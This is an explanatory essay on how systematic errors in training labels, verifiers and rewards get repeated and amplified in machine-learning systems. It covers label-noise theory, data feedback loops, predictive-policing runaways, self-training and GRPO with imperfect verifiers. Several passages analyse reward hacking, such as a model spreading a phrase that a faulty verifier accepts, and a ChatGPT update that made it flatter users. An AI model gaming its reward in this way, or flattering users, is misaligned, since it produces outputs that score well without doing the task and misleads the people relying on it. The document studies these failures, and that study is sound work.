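# How small systematic errors in training grow into large errors of behaviour

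## Random and systematic errors, and three ways they are repeated

Machine learning builds software from examples and scores instead of rules written by a programmer. Both the examples and the scores contain mistakes, most of which do little damage. Some recur in the same direction often enough that the system learns them as if they were part of the task. A fault in a few per cent of the training material can then appear in nearly every output of a certain kind. The result may be harmless, as with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to a reward that favoured creature metaphors. But the same process can operate in systems that read X-rays or transcribe speech. Researchers have studied it under several names, including label noise, bias amplification, data feedback and reward hacking (outputs that score well without doing the task).

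### Learning from labels and learning from rewards

A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as the word "dog" for a photograph or a transcript for a recording. To train an image recogniser, developers feed a photograph to a neural network, compare its answer with the label, and adjust the network's weights to make the labelled answer more likely next time. The weights are numbers that set how strongly the network's parts act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose systems. After many adjustments, the network has learned regularities that link pictures to labels, and it applies them to pictures outside the training set. The procedure doesn't check whether a label is true, so a wrong label changes the weights just as a right one does.

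Chatbots usually go through a further stage called reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that earn a higher reward, a number that rates an output. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the steps. The developer presents a prompt, the model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. The rating may come from people, another model, or a program that compares the final answer to a sum with the correct one. A program or model that decides whether an output earns the reward is called a verifier. A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong output and a false negative when it rejects a right one.

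Labels normally stay fixed while a model trains on them, but rewards depend on the model's outputs. As training changes those outputs, it also changes which mistakes the verifier makes and how often.

### An example with 300 wrong labels

Suppose that a firm collects 10,000 photographs of ten kinds of animal, 1,000 of each, and that 300 of them (3%) are labelled wrongly. The labeller may have pressed wrong keys by accident, scattering the errors over all the animals and wrong answers. About 12 of any 400 photographs of the same animal would then have a wrong label, and the other 388 would have the right one. Alternatively, the labeller may have mistaken 300 of the set's 400 dogs in snow for wolves, so that 75% of that subgroup is labelled "wolf".

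A model that learns the most common label for each recognisable kind of picture makes no mistakes in the scattered case, but in the concentrated case it labels all 400 dogs in snow as wolves, including the 100 that the labeller got right. The table shows the results on 10,000 new photographs with the same mix, for this model and for one that reproduces labels in the same proportions as the training set.

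| Where the 300 wrong labels fall | Share of wrong labels there | Errors of a model that learns the majority label | Errors of a model that copies the proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered over all 10,000 photographs | 3% | 0 | about 300 |
| Among the 400 dogs in snow | 75% | 400 | about 300 |

The scattered mistakes are random errors because, given the right answer, nothing else about the picture makes a mistake more or less likely. The snow mistakes are systematic errors because they depend on a property of the picture, so they recur in the same direction and a model can learn them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for rewards. It defines random noise as independent of the question and the model's output given the true reward, and a systematic error as a function of both the question and the output.

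*Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) makes a finer division for label errors. It separates class-dependent noise, which comes from confusion between particular classes, from instance-dependent noise, which depends on the features of each example; a blurry X-ray is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. Class-dependent noise falls between random and systematic error. If labellers mark one dog in ten as a wolf regardless of the picture, the errors depend only on the true class, but the wrong label is always "wolf". *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization* (2018) counts such errors as systematic because they mislead a classifier in one direction, and therefore more strongly than random errors do.

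The damage in the example depends on whether the model can tell snow from grass. If it cannot, it learns a single label for all 1,000 dogs, and that label is correct because 700 of them are labelled correctly. If it can, the damage also depends on whether more than half of the labels among the 400 are wrong. A model that learns the majority label makes no mistakes if 190 are wrong, but 400 mistakes if 210 are.

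Real networks do not always predict the majority label. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) reduced the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, to "animal" and "object". They then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object", which made 3% of all labels wrong, and trained a network until it fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects, but other animals were largely unaffected. None of the training labels was "cat", yet the network distinguished cats from other animals and reproduced the error at about the rate the experimenters had introduced. A simpler network that could not distinguish cats from dogs did not show this pattern, which fits the point about snow.

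Nakkiran and Bansal also found that some common practices push a model away from copying and towards the majority label: taking a vote among many networks, stopping training early, or adding a penalty that keeps the model from fitting every example. These practices help when 30% of the cats are mislabelled. It follows that they would do harm if 75% of a subgroup were mislabelled, because the majority label would then be wrong.

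Random errors do not always average out either. *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) proves, for a small two-layer network and simplified data, that training with randomly flipped labels has two stages. The network first fits the correctly labelled examples, and at that point it assigns even the mislabelled ones to their true classes. If training continues until it fits nearly everything, it memorises wrong labels, and its error on new data is at least half the smaller of the two flipping rates. The new data in this proof reuse irrelevant details from the training examples, which lets the memorised mistakes reappear, so the size of the bound is a poor guide to errors on ordinary photographs. The order of the stages matters more here, because random errors do their harm late, through memorisation of single examples. Stopping earlier therefore avoids much of that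 harm, but it does not help with a systematic error like the one involving dogs in snow.

Systematic errors are also harder to notice. Developers usually measure accuracy on labelled examples kept out of training. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that if the same mechanism labelled those examples too, they contain the same systematic errors. Suppose that the firm's labeller also prepares a test set of 10,000 photographs and again labels 300 of 400 dogs in snow as wolves. The model that calls all 400 wolves disagrees with only 100 test labels and scores 99%, although its true accuracy is 96%. A model that gets every photograph right disagrees with 300 test labels and scores 97%, so a developer who chooses by score will choose the worse model.

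### Three routes of repetition

A mistake in training material can remain isolated, but it becomes a large problem when it is repeated within one training run, from one model to the next, or through use of a finished model.

Within a run, training rewards the same mistake many times. Suppose a verifier is meant to check arithmetic but accepts any answer containing a certain phrase. At the start, perhaps 2 answers in 100 contain the phrase. These answers earn the reward whether or not the sum is right, so each update makes the phrase more common. By the time half the answers contain it, the fault affects 25 times as many answers as at the start, even though the verifier is unchanged. If the verifier erred at random, the model could not learn to exploit its errors, because no feature of an answer would make a mistaken acceptance more likely. Egashira and colleagues note that the rates of false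 positives and false negatives stay constant under random noise but can shift during training under systematic errors. In their experiments, moderate random noise mainly slowed learning, while several kinds of systematic false positive stopped improvement early or reversed it. Systematic errors do not always ruin a run, however, since systematic false negatives mostly caused delay.

Wrong labels work in a similar but more limited way, because their number does not rise during training. Each of the 300 "wolf" labels pushes the weights towards the same link between snow and wolves, whereas scattered mistakes push in different directions and partly cancel.

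Errors pass from one model to the next through data feedback, in which a model's outputs enter the training data of its successors. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, describe a photo-tagging model whose users post the tagged pictures online, where the developer later collects them as training data. They imagine pictures of health workers that could equally show a doctor or a nurse, in a dataset with twice as many nurses as doctors. A model that always gives the likeliest label tags every such picture "nurse". If the dataset began with 3,000 pictures, 2,000 of them tagged "nurse", and the model then adds 3,000 of its own, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and another 3,000 bring it to 89%. A model that tags a random two-thirds of the pictures "nurse" leaves the share unchanged. The original labels may all have been correct, since a skew in the data and a rule for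 turning uncertainty into a single answer were enough to start the process. This is also a practical concern. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking their translation model's output to avoid training on it unknowingly.

A finished model can also repeat a fault many times simply because people use it a lot. A system that answers 1% of requests wrongly gives 10,000 wrong answers a day if it handles a million requests, and 100,000 if it handles ten million, though its error rate is the same. One example is Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written answers above its search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the start-up Oumi checked 4,326 searches for the New York Times and judged 85% of the answers correct with one version of Google's model and 91% with the next. The Miami Herald reported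 that, with more than 5 trillion searches a year, this means tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The figure is about 50 million if every search brings up an Overview, and lower if only some do. Google says the study has "serious holes". The error rate fell by six percentage points between the two versions, but if use had doubled, the number of wrong answers would still have risen.

### Amplification

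Amplification occurs when a model shows an error or a skew more often than the data or signal it learned from. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, measure it as how strongly a model's predictions favour a class for some group, minus how strongly the labels do. A positive value means that the model has amplified the skew, a negative value that it has dampened it, and zero that it has reproduced it exactly. A model that scores zero can still be wrong often, as when it learns from labels that call 75% of dogs in snow wolves and mislabels the same share itself.

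Training on fixed labels can amplify an error, as when 75% becomes 100%. In the idealised example, the error rate within a subgroup can at most double, because a majority-learning model adopts a wrong label only if more than half the subgroup already carries it (with two labels in play). Averaged over the whole collection, the change looks smaller, from 3% of labels to 4% of predictions. Rewards have no such limit, since a fault that affects 2% of outputs at the start can affect nearly all of them at the end. Data feedback can also amplify an error, because each model's skew becomes part of the next model's starting point, although fresh human labels work against this. Heavy use of an unchanged model increases the number of harms but not their rate, which changes only if the outputs return to training or the mix of requests changes.

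### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can show that an outcome must follow from stated assumptions, and it can locate thresholds, such as the one-half in the example. It does not show how closely a working system meets those assumptions, and the proofs tend to concern small networks and tidy data.

Experiments come closest to establishing cause. The researcher introduces a known error, keeps everything else the same, and compares the result with a clean run. This requires knowing the right answers, which is why Egashira and colleagues used sums. They acknowledge that their method is limited because they wrote the error patterns by hand, while a real verifier may have several faults that interact.

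Checking a deployed system's outputs against an independent standard can show that an error occurs, how often, and for whom, but it seldom reveals the cause. Even if Oumi's count of wrong search answers is accurate, we cannot tell from it whether a given mistake came from a label, a reward or a bad web page.

Developers can inspect the reward signals and training data, which outsiders cannot, so their reports are often the only account of why a commercial model went wrong. Outsiders can rarely rerun the training to check. The wording of these reports also matters. When OpenAI explained why an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, its "early assessment" was that several changes "may have played a part" in combination. That is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison in which the developer removes one change at a time.

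## Theory: wrong labels and retraining on a model's own labels

### When wrong labels leave the best rule unchanged

A learning program can count how often a candidate rule disagrees with the labels, even though it cannot compare the rule with the truth. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, proved that this count is a good enough guide if the wrong labels are random and make up less than half of the total. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from the results of past searches. Some searches miss hidden goods, and others incriminate a traveller after someone else has put goods in the traveller's bag.

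Let f be the chance that a label is wrong, the same for every example. A rule that errs on a share w of examples can disagree with a label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label right, which happens in a share w(1 − f) of cases, or the rule is right and the label wrong, which happens in a share (1 − w)f. The total is

f + w(1 − 2f).

A perfect rule has w = 0 and disagrees with a share f of the labels. Every other rule disagrees with more, as long as f is below one-half. If 30% of labels are wrong, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of all labels, and a rule that errs on 10% of examples disagrees with 34%. Imperfect rules also stay in the same order, because random label errors shrink the gap in disagreement between any two rules by the same factor.

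Random errors do increase the number of examples a learner needs, because they narrow the gap between how well the true rule and a bad rule fit the labels. Suppose there are N candidate rules, a share f of the labels is wrong, and we accept a chance c of ending up with a rule that errs on more than a share w of cases. Angluin and Laird's argument shows that 2 ln(2N/c) / (w(1 − 2f))² examples are then enough. For 1,000 rules, a tolerated error of 10% and a 1% chance of failure, that means about 15,300 examples when 30% of labels are wrong and about 244,000 when 45% are. With perfect labels, a simpler formula gives 116 examples. When exactly half the labels are wrong, they carry no information, and when more than half are wrong, the reverse of the true rule fits them better than the true rule does.

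The result depends on the errors being independent of the example. Angluin and Laird contrast this assumption with a harsher model in which an adversary chooses some of the examples and labels them at will. For a very wide range of problems, no method can guarantee an error rate below 1% if the adversary controls 1% of the examples.

Systematic errors can arise without an adversary when the rate of wrong labels varies from one kind of example to another. The formula then applies to each kind separately. Compared with a perfect rule, a rule that gets a whole group wrong changes the rate of disagreement with the labels by the group's share of the data times (1 − 2f), where f is now the rate of wrong labels inside the group. This change is negative when f exceeds one-half. The dogs in snow from the earlier example make up 4% of the photographs, and 75% of their labels are wrong, so a rule that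 calls them all wolves disagrees with the labels 2 points less often than a perfect rule does. The rate of wrong labels has to stay below one-half inside every group that the learner can recognise, even when the overall rate is only 3%, as it is here.

Label errors that are more common on some pictures than others can mislead a learner even when the error rate is below one-half everywhere, if none of the learner's candidate rules is perfect. For example, a learner might have to choose between rule A, which errs on 10% of pictures, and rule B, which errs on a different 20%. If all labels are right in the first group but 40% are wrong in the second, A's mistakes add 10 percentage points of disagreement with the labels compared with a perfect rule, and B's add only 4. The learner therefore picks B, which is wrong twice as often.

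Class-dependent label errors cause mistakes on ambiguous examples. Suppose labellers mark 40% of dogs as wolves but never mark wolves as dogs. Among clear pictures of dogs, 60% of the labels still read "dog", so a model that learns the majority label gets them right. But if a certain kind of blurred picture shows a dog 70% of the time and a wolf otherwise, only 42% of its labels read "dog" (60% of 70%), and the model answers "wolf". It will answer "dog" only for pictures that are at least 83% likely to show one. A developer who knew the 40% figure could correct this by having the model answer "dog" whenever more than 30% of the labels for that kind of picture read "dog". If the errors were equally common in both directions, the threshold would stay at 50% and need no correction.

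### Machines that learn from their own decisions

In all these cases the wrong labels exist before training starts. When a machine supplies its own labels, its mistakes depend on what it has learned so far, so they lack the independence that protects a learner from random errors. Engineers studied this problem in the 1960s in machines that detect signals in noise. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyses a machine that learns to detect a fixed but unknown pattern that appears at random times. If a teacher tells the machine each time whether the pattern was present, it converges to the best possible detector. If the machine's own output replaces the teacher, it never reaches that optimum, but "in any practical case it performs almost as well".

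According to Kazakos (1974), in *Optimal Design of an Unsupervised Adaptive Classifier with Unknown Priors*, Scudder's machine estimates the pattern by averaging the observations it has classified as containing it. Those classifications depend partly on noise, so the average is biased. Suppose, for example, that the pattern raises a reading from 0 to 1 and is present half the time, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The machine reports the pattern when a reading exceeds half its current estimate of the pattern's strength. Even if it starts with the correct estimate, the readings it accepts average 1.40, because it accepts the ones that noise has pushed up. As it keeps updating, the estimate settles near 1.59.

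That is a large error in the estimate, yet the share of wrong decisions rises only from 30.9% to 31.6%. The higher cut-off adds misses but prevents nearly as many false alarms. If the pattern has strength 4 instead of 1, the estimate ends up within about half a per cent of the truth.

Davisson and Schwartz (1970), in *Analysis of a decision-directed receiver with unknown priors*, described a worse outcome, which they called a runaway. Their receiver must tell two signals apart without knowing how common each one is, and it estimates this from the frequency of its own past decisions. In a runaway, a series of wrong decisions spoils the estimate, the spoiled estimate leads to more wrong decisions, and the estimate goes to 0 or 1. They proved that a runaway always has some chance of happening, that it is certain when the signal is too weak relative to the noise, and that it is quite improbable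 even at moderate signal strengths.

The decision rule that Kazakos sets out explains the difference. The higher the receiver's estimate of how common signal A is, the less evidence it needs to decide for A. Suppose that A and B are equally common, but chance has pushed the early estimate for A to 60%. If the two signals differ by one standard deviation of the noise, the receiver decides for A in 64% of cases, and the estimate climbs further. If they differ by two standard deviations, it decides for A in only 55% of cases, and the estimate falls back towards the true 50%. The estimate changes from climbing to falling when the difference is about 1.3 standard deviations. At two, the estimate would have to pass 99.9% before the receiver's decisions pushed it higher. Whether an early mistake grows or fades therefore depends on how strong the evidence in each new observation is, compared with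 the influence of the estimate built from past decisions.

A receiver that avoids runaway can still settle on a wrong value. With signals two standard deviations apart and a true frequency of 60% for A, the estimate ends near 63%, a slight overestimate of the more common signal. Kazakos removed this bias by having the receiver calculate how often it would decide for A if its current estimate were true, and change the estimate only when the actual frequency differs. For an estimate of 60%, the calculated frequency is about 62%, so the estimate stays at 60% if the receiver does decide for A that often. The receiver can calculate its own error rates only if it is known exactly how each signal looks in noise, and a developer who trains on photographs from the internet doesn't have this kind of knowledge.

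### How far fresh human labels limit the drift

The developer does have something that the receiver lacked, which is a supply of labels from people. Taori and Hashimoto worked out how much this helps. In their model of data feedback, the first dataset contains only human labels. Each later round adds m new human labels and k labels from the current model, and the developer then retrains on everything collected so far. They follow a single statistic, such as the share of pictures tagged "nurse". Let d be the largest gap that training can open between this share in a model's output and the share in the data on which it trained. Their theorem puts a ceiling on the distance between any later model and the original human labels:

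d(m + k)/m.

This ceiling follows by induction. Suppose the training data have so far drifted from the human figure by at most dk/m, which is true at the start, when the drift is zero. The current model adds at most d, so its labels are off by at most dk/m + d = d(m + k)/m. The next batch contains k of those labels and m human labels with no drift, so its average drift is at most k/(m + k) × d(m + k)/m = dk/m. Neither the old data nor the new batch has drifted by more than dk/m, so their mixture hasn't either, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. The model itself can be off by another d.

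If d is 2 percentage points and each round uses as many human labels as model labels, the data can drift by at most 2 points and the model by at most 4, however many rounds follow. With four model labels for every human one, the limits are 8 and 10 points. The limits depend on the proportion of human labels among the new ones, so a developer who doubles the number of model labels has to double the number of human labels to keep the limits the same.

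If m = 0, the formula divides by zero and there is no fixed ceiling. The possible drift then grows at a rate that depends on whether the developer keeps the old data. Taori and Hashimoto give a longer version of the bound that counts rounds. With m = 0 and the old data kept, it rises by about 2.3d each time the dataset grows tenfold. Starting from 50,000 human labels and adding 5,000 model labels a round, a model with d = 2 could be off by 6.5 points after 90 rounds and by 11 after 990. Keeping the original labels therefore slows the possible drift without stopping it. If the developer instead trains each model only on the previous model's labels, the possible drift grows by 2 points every round and reaches 50 points after 25 rounds.

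The theorem assumes that d holds for any way of labelling the same pictures, that d does not grow with the dataset, and that the mix of pictures stays the same. It also does not show whether the human labels are right. If people label 75% of dogs in snow as wolves, new labels from the same people keep the model's rate close to 75%.

### Why choosing the likeliest label amplifies a skew

The size of d depends largely on how a model turns uncertainty into a label. In Taori and Hashimoto's example of health workers, two-thirds of the training labels for ambiguous pictures are "nurse", so a model that labels every such picture "nurse" is 33 points away from its training data. If 51% of the labels had been "nurse", the gap would have been 49 points. In the two-thirds example, with equal numbers of new human and model labels, the ceiling is above 100% and therefore doesn't limit the bias. The dataset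 moves towards 83% nurses, halfway between the human figure and the model's, and the model stays at 100%.

A model that samples its labels in the training proportions has an average d of zero, so the ceiling is also zero. But such a model is less accurate. The most likely label is right for 67% of these pictures, while a sampled label is right for 56% (two-thirds of the nurses and one-third of the doctors). A developer who selects models by accuracy will therefore prefer those that amplify.

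Taori and Hashimoto point out that a network which fits all its training labels can reproduce their proportions, as if it were sampling, even though it always outputs its top choice. Nakkiran and Bansal's network did this with the mislabelled cats. Taori and Hashimoto's retraining experiments, which a later section covers, include models that do this and models that don't.

Many systems will fall between pure sampling and always choosing the likeliest label. A simple recurrence with invented numbers illustrates this middle range. It measures skew in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of the favoured label. Log-odds are zero when p is 50% and grow without limit as p approaches 100%. In the recurrence, each model trains only on its predecessor's labels and multiplies their log-odds by a fixed factor. The factor is 1 for pure sampling and infinite for always choosing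 the likeliest label.

| Rounds of retraining | Factor 1.2 | Factor 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53% | 53% |
| 5 | 57% | 51% |
| 10 | 68% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

With a factor of 1.2, the first five rounds add only 4 points, which a developer could easily attribute to chance. Most of the growth comes after the tenth round. A factor below 1 makes the skew fade, but it pulls every share towards 50%, so it would erase a real difference between two groups as readily as a false one.

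New human labels also change the outcome here. If they make up half of each round's data and have the original 53% skew, a model with a factor of 1.2 settles at 54.5%.

### When predictions decide which data arrive

The limit on drift no longer applies if a model's output also changes which examples reach the developer. In the standard example, predictive policing, a program uses records of discovered crime to decide where to send patrols, and the patrols then discover crime where they go. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign and Friedler, 2017) proved that, in a mathematical model, such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. This can happen even if every record is accurate, because the system uses the number of crimes found as a measure of the number committed.

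An urn of coloured balls can reproduce the effect. It starts with 100 red balls for district A and 100 black ones for district B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and return the ball, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. Patrols find crime on 60% of days in A and 50% of days in B, so dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give A 55% of them. But red balls multiply faster, both because crime is more common in A and because the police go there more often. On average, A's share passes 55% when the urn holds about 550 balls, reaches 61% at 2,600 and 72% at 35,000, and keeps rising towards 100%. If the two districts have equal crime rates, chance in the early days determines where the division of patrols settles.

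Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the police went, so they have the same role as human labels in data feedback. If reports supply about half the new balls, in proportion to true crime, A's share levels off near 59%, which is well below 100% but still above 55%. Ensign and Friedler also conclude that reported incidents weaken the runaway feedback in their model but cannot remove it entirely.

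They show that changing the inputs to the prediction program can remove it. In the urn, one such change is to weight each discovered crime by the inverse of the chance of a patrol. If the police visit a district one day in four, each crime they find there counts as four. The two colours then grow in proportion to crime alone, and A's share tends to 55%. The proof concerns a model, so it does not establish how far any city's patrols have drifted.

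People can also alter the data by adapting to the model. *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) considers a college that uses a model to admit students and retrains it each year, partly on the model's own decisions. Applicants improve their applications to meet the previous year's standard, so the model labels a larger share of them "qualified" than in its training data. The next model, trained partly on those labels, is more lenient. In one small illustration, the training set begins with two qualified applicants out of four. Four new applicants adapt, and three of them become truly qualified, but the model labels all four as qualified. Adding these four and two human-labelled cases raises the qualified share of the training set from 50% to 70%.

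Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round in this setting, and that it approaches 100% if there are too few human labels relative to model labels. In many of their test datasets, one human label for every twenty model labels was too few. The share of applicants who are truly qualified can fall at the same time, because an easier standard gives people less reason to improve. The proof assumes that the model learns exactly how the labels in its training data depend on the applicants' features.

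### When self-training corrects errors

Retraining on a model's own labels, called self-training, is also a standard way to improve a model. A teacher model labels unlabelled examples, and a student model trains on these pseudo-labels as if they were correct. The student gains nothing by copying the teacher exactly, so it needs another source of information, often a requirement to give similar examples the same answer.

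Suppose a collection of photographs is made up of groups of nine near-identical shots, and each group has one correct label out of two possible labels. The student must give every photograph in a group the same label, so it uses the label the teacher gave most often in that group. In every row of the table, the teacher mislabels 10% of the photographs.

| Where the teacher's errors fall | Teacher's error rate | Student's error rate |
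|---|---|---|
| Independently over all photographs | 10% | about 0.1% |
| On all nine shots in 10% of the groups | 10% | 10% |
| On five of the nine shots in 18% of the groups | 10% | 18% |

The student corrects a teacher's mistake when the teacher is right about most of the examples that the student treats as similar. This is the same limit of one-half that applied to a labeller's errors. A teacher with a low overall error rate can still be wrong about most of the examples in one group that the student treats as similar.

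Systematic errors often fail this condition because, by definition, they cluster around some property of the input. A teacher that has learned to label dogs in snow as wolves will mislabel nearly all the photographs most similar to any given dog in snow. But the condition depends on which photographs the student treats as similar, which a developer can partly control. If training pairs each photograph with a copy on a different background and requires the same answer for both, the student can group dogs in snow with dogs on grass. In the original example, 700 of the 1,000 dogs had correct labels, so most labels across both settings are correct and the student can recover from the error. To use this technique, the developer must first suspect the background and be right that it is irrelevant. Where the setting helps identify an animal, the technique destroys useful information.

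Discarding pseudo-labels the teacher is unsure about removes mistakes that come from ambiguous pictures, but it can miss mistakes the teacher learned from wrong labels. A teacher that learned from 75% wrong labels can be 75% confident in the wrong answer, and a cut-off at 70% confidence would keep all of those mistakes. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) warn in *Generalization Under Scrutiny* that self-training in object detection, where a model must draw a box around each object as well as name it, inherits the original annotators' biases, such as drawing boxes too tightly, and can amplify them.

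A separate checker can supply the missing information if its mistakes differ from the teacher's. *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) derives a condition under which a self-improving system can expect to improve, which is that the combined noise from producing and checking answers is small enough relative to the useful signal. A system that doesn't meet this condition may still improve. The preprint also argues that self-correction typically fails when the checker is as noisy as the model it checks. Low noise alone is not enough, because a checker can consistently accept the same wrong answer. The rules of Go or a proof-checking program can reject an answer that the model would accept, whereas a copy of the teacher will usually approve the teacher's mistakes.

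## Theory: errors in rewards, value estimates and chains of actions

A checker's mistakes matter more once its verdicts become rewards, because training then moves the model towards whatever the checker accepts. How far one mistake moves the model depends on how the training method turns rewards into updates. For language models, the method is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces GRPO to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

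### One wrong verdict among four answers

In GRPO the model writes several answers to a question, and the verifier gives each one a reward, here 1 or 0. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. An update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely, and advantages further from zero have a stronger effect.

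Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If the verifier wrongly accepts the second answer as well, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages become +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update now reinforces the accepted wrong answer as strongly as the right one, and the right one 42% less than before.

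If the verifier instead gives a false negative, rejecting the only right answer, all four rewards and advantages are 0, so the model learns nothing from the question.

Mistakes are reinforced most strongly when none of the model's answers to a question is right. If one of them is wrongly accepted, its advantage in a group of G answers is √(G − 1), which is 1.73 for four answers, 2.65 for eight and 3.87 for sixteen. The advantage is this large because the calculation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is small when nearly all the rewards are the same. A false positive on a very hard question therefore changes the model more than one on a question of medium difficulty.

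### Random verifier errors

Over many questions, random verdicts of this kind partly cancel. Suppose the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, in both cases at random. Right answers then earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, 0.7, is

J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an answer's expected reward is the false-positive rate plus J times its correct reward, where J is 1 minus the sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates. Subtracting the group average removes the added false-positive rate, so only the factor J remains. If both error rates equal f, J is 1 − 2f, the same factor by which random label errors narrow the gap between a good rule and a bad one.

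Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) work out in *Rate or Fate?* how J affects training under GRPO. They treat each question separately, group the possible answers into a few recurring approaches, and assume very small updates. If J is above zero, the share of wrong answers falls towards zero. If J is zero, the verifier accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and the share changes only by chance, depending on which answers the model writes. If J is below zero, the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones, and wrong answers come to dominate. Random errors that leave J positive therefore slow learning but do not change its final result.

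This can hold even when most of the rewarded answers are wrong. Suppose the model solves a question 1% of the time and the verifier accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 83% of accepted answers are then wrong, yet J is 0.95. Because the verifier rejects most wrong answers, their average advantage is slightly negative (−0.04), while a right answer has an advantage of about 4.

J alone does not determine how much learning slows. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, points out that J is the exact factor only when the method subtracts the average reward without also dividing by the standard deviation. Dividing adds a second factor, which depends on how hard the question is. In Rad and colleagues' formula, the gap in average advantage between right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. The table applies this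 formula to two verifiers, each with a J of 0.7, and gives the gap as a percentage of what a perfect verifier would produce.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Verifier accepts 30% of wrong answers | Verifier rejects 30% of right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 95% | 83% | 32% |

False positives do more damage on hard questions, and false negatives do more on easy ones. This fits Rad and colleagues' training runs, in which the model initially solved about one problem in eight and false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

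The claim that random errors only slow training also assumes that training can go on indefinitely. With a fixed budget, a slower run ends at lower accuracy. Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the pull of the reward balances the penalty. Random errors lower J, which weakens that pull, so they reduce the final accuracy however long the run lasts.

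GRPO can amplify a skew in a model's answers even when every answer is graded correctly. Suppose a question has two equally good solution methods, and the model uses one of them in 60% of its correct answers. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces the more common one more often. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the method with the higher initial share eventually displaces the other completely. A mild preference thus becomes a fixed habit, although accuracy on that question does not suffer.

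### Why the J result does not cover systematic errors

Cai and colleagues assume that the verifier's errors are random when they derive the factor J. That assumption fails if the verifier accepts every answer that contains a particular phrase.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading J can then be. On a hard question, 1% of the model's answers are right, 2% are wrong but contain the phrase, and 97% are wrong without it. The verifier accepts every right answer and, among the wrong ones, only the roughly 2% that contain the phrase, so J starts at 0.98, close to perfect. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the share of right answers then climbs from 1% to about 7% before falling back towards zero, while the share of answers with the phrase approaches 100%. As the phrase spreads, the false-positive rate rises and J shrinks towards zero, but never drops below it.

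The right answers lose for the same reason as the less common method of solution, which is that they earn the same reward as the answers with the phrase but start at half the frequency. If the starting shares had been reversed, the right answers would have won. In a real network, the phrase probably has a further advantage that this example leaves out, because the same phrase can work on every question, while the right answer is different each time.

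Gupta and Joshi call the lack of a general theory for such errors under GRPO the largest open problem in the field. The problem is hard partly because the outcome depends on whether the model can find the trigger, the property of an output that causes the verifier's error. Some systematic errors don't spread. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that wrong programs that passed weak software tests did not become more common during training.

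### Choosing the highest score

Developers also use scores to pick the best of many outputs. Suppose a scoring model mistakenly gives 1% of outputs a higher score than any correctly scored output receives. If a system writes 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, it keeps an overscored one whenever the batch contains any. The probability of that is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. It is about 10% for a batch of ten and nearly 100% for a batch of 1,000.

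Selecting outputs by score makes even random scoring errors harmful, because a user who receives only the chosen output sees overscored outputs far more often than they occur. If a developer then trains on the chosen outputs, random errors again do less harm than systematic ones. Randomly overscored outputs share nothing the model could learn, so they mainly waste training, while outputs overscored because of the same trigger all reinforce the same fault.

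A learned reward can therefore have a low average error and still produce a bad model. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and 99% of a model's outputs deserve 0.6 and receive it, while the other 1% deserve 0 and receive 1. The average error is 0.01, which would look excellent in a test on the model's current outputs. But reinforcement learning without any restraint would lead to a model that produces only the worthless 1%.

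A KL penalty limits this by a calculable amount. Ideally, training with the penalty multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/b) and then rescales the results, where b is the weight of the penalty. With b = 0.2, the overscored outputs grow from 1% to 7% of the total. With b = 0.05, they grow to 97%, and the average reward that the outputs deserve falls from 0.59 to 0.02. However, a strong penalty would hold back a rare and truly excellent kind of output just as firmly, because the calculation uses only the scores and the starting probabilities.

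The error that matters is the error on outputs that training will favour, and a test on the starting model's outputs contains few of those. Gupta and Joshi note that earlier theory on corrupted rewards reached a similar conclusion, that errors in a few situations can be enough to cause a nearly worst-case result.

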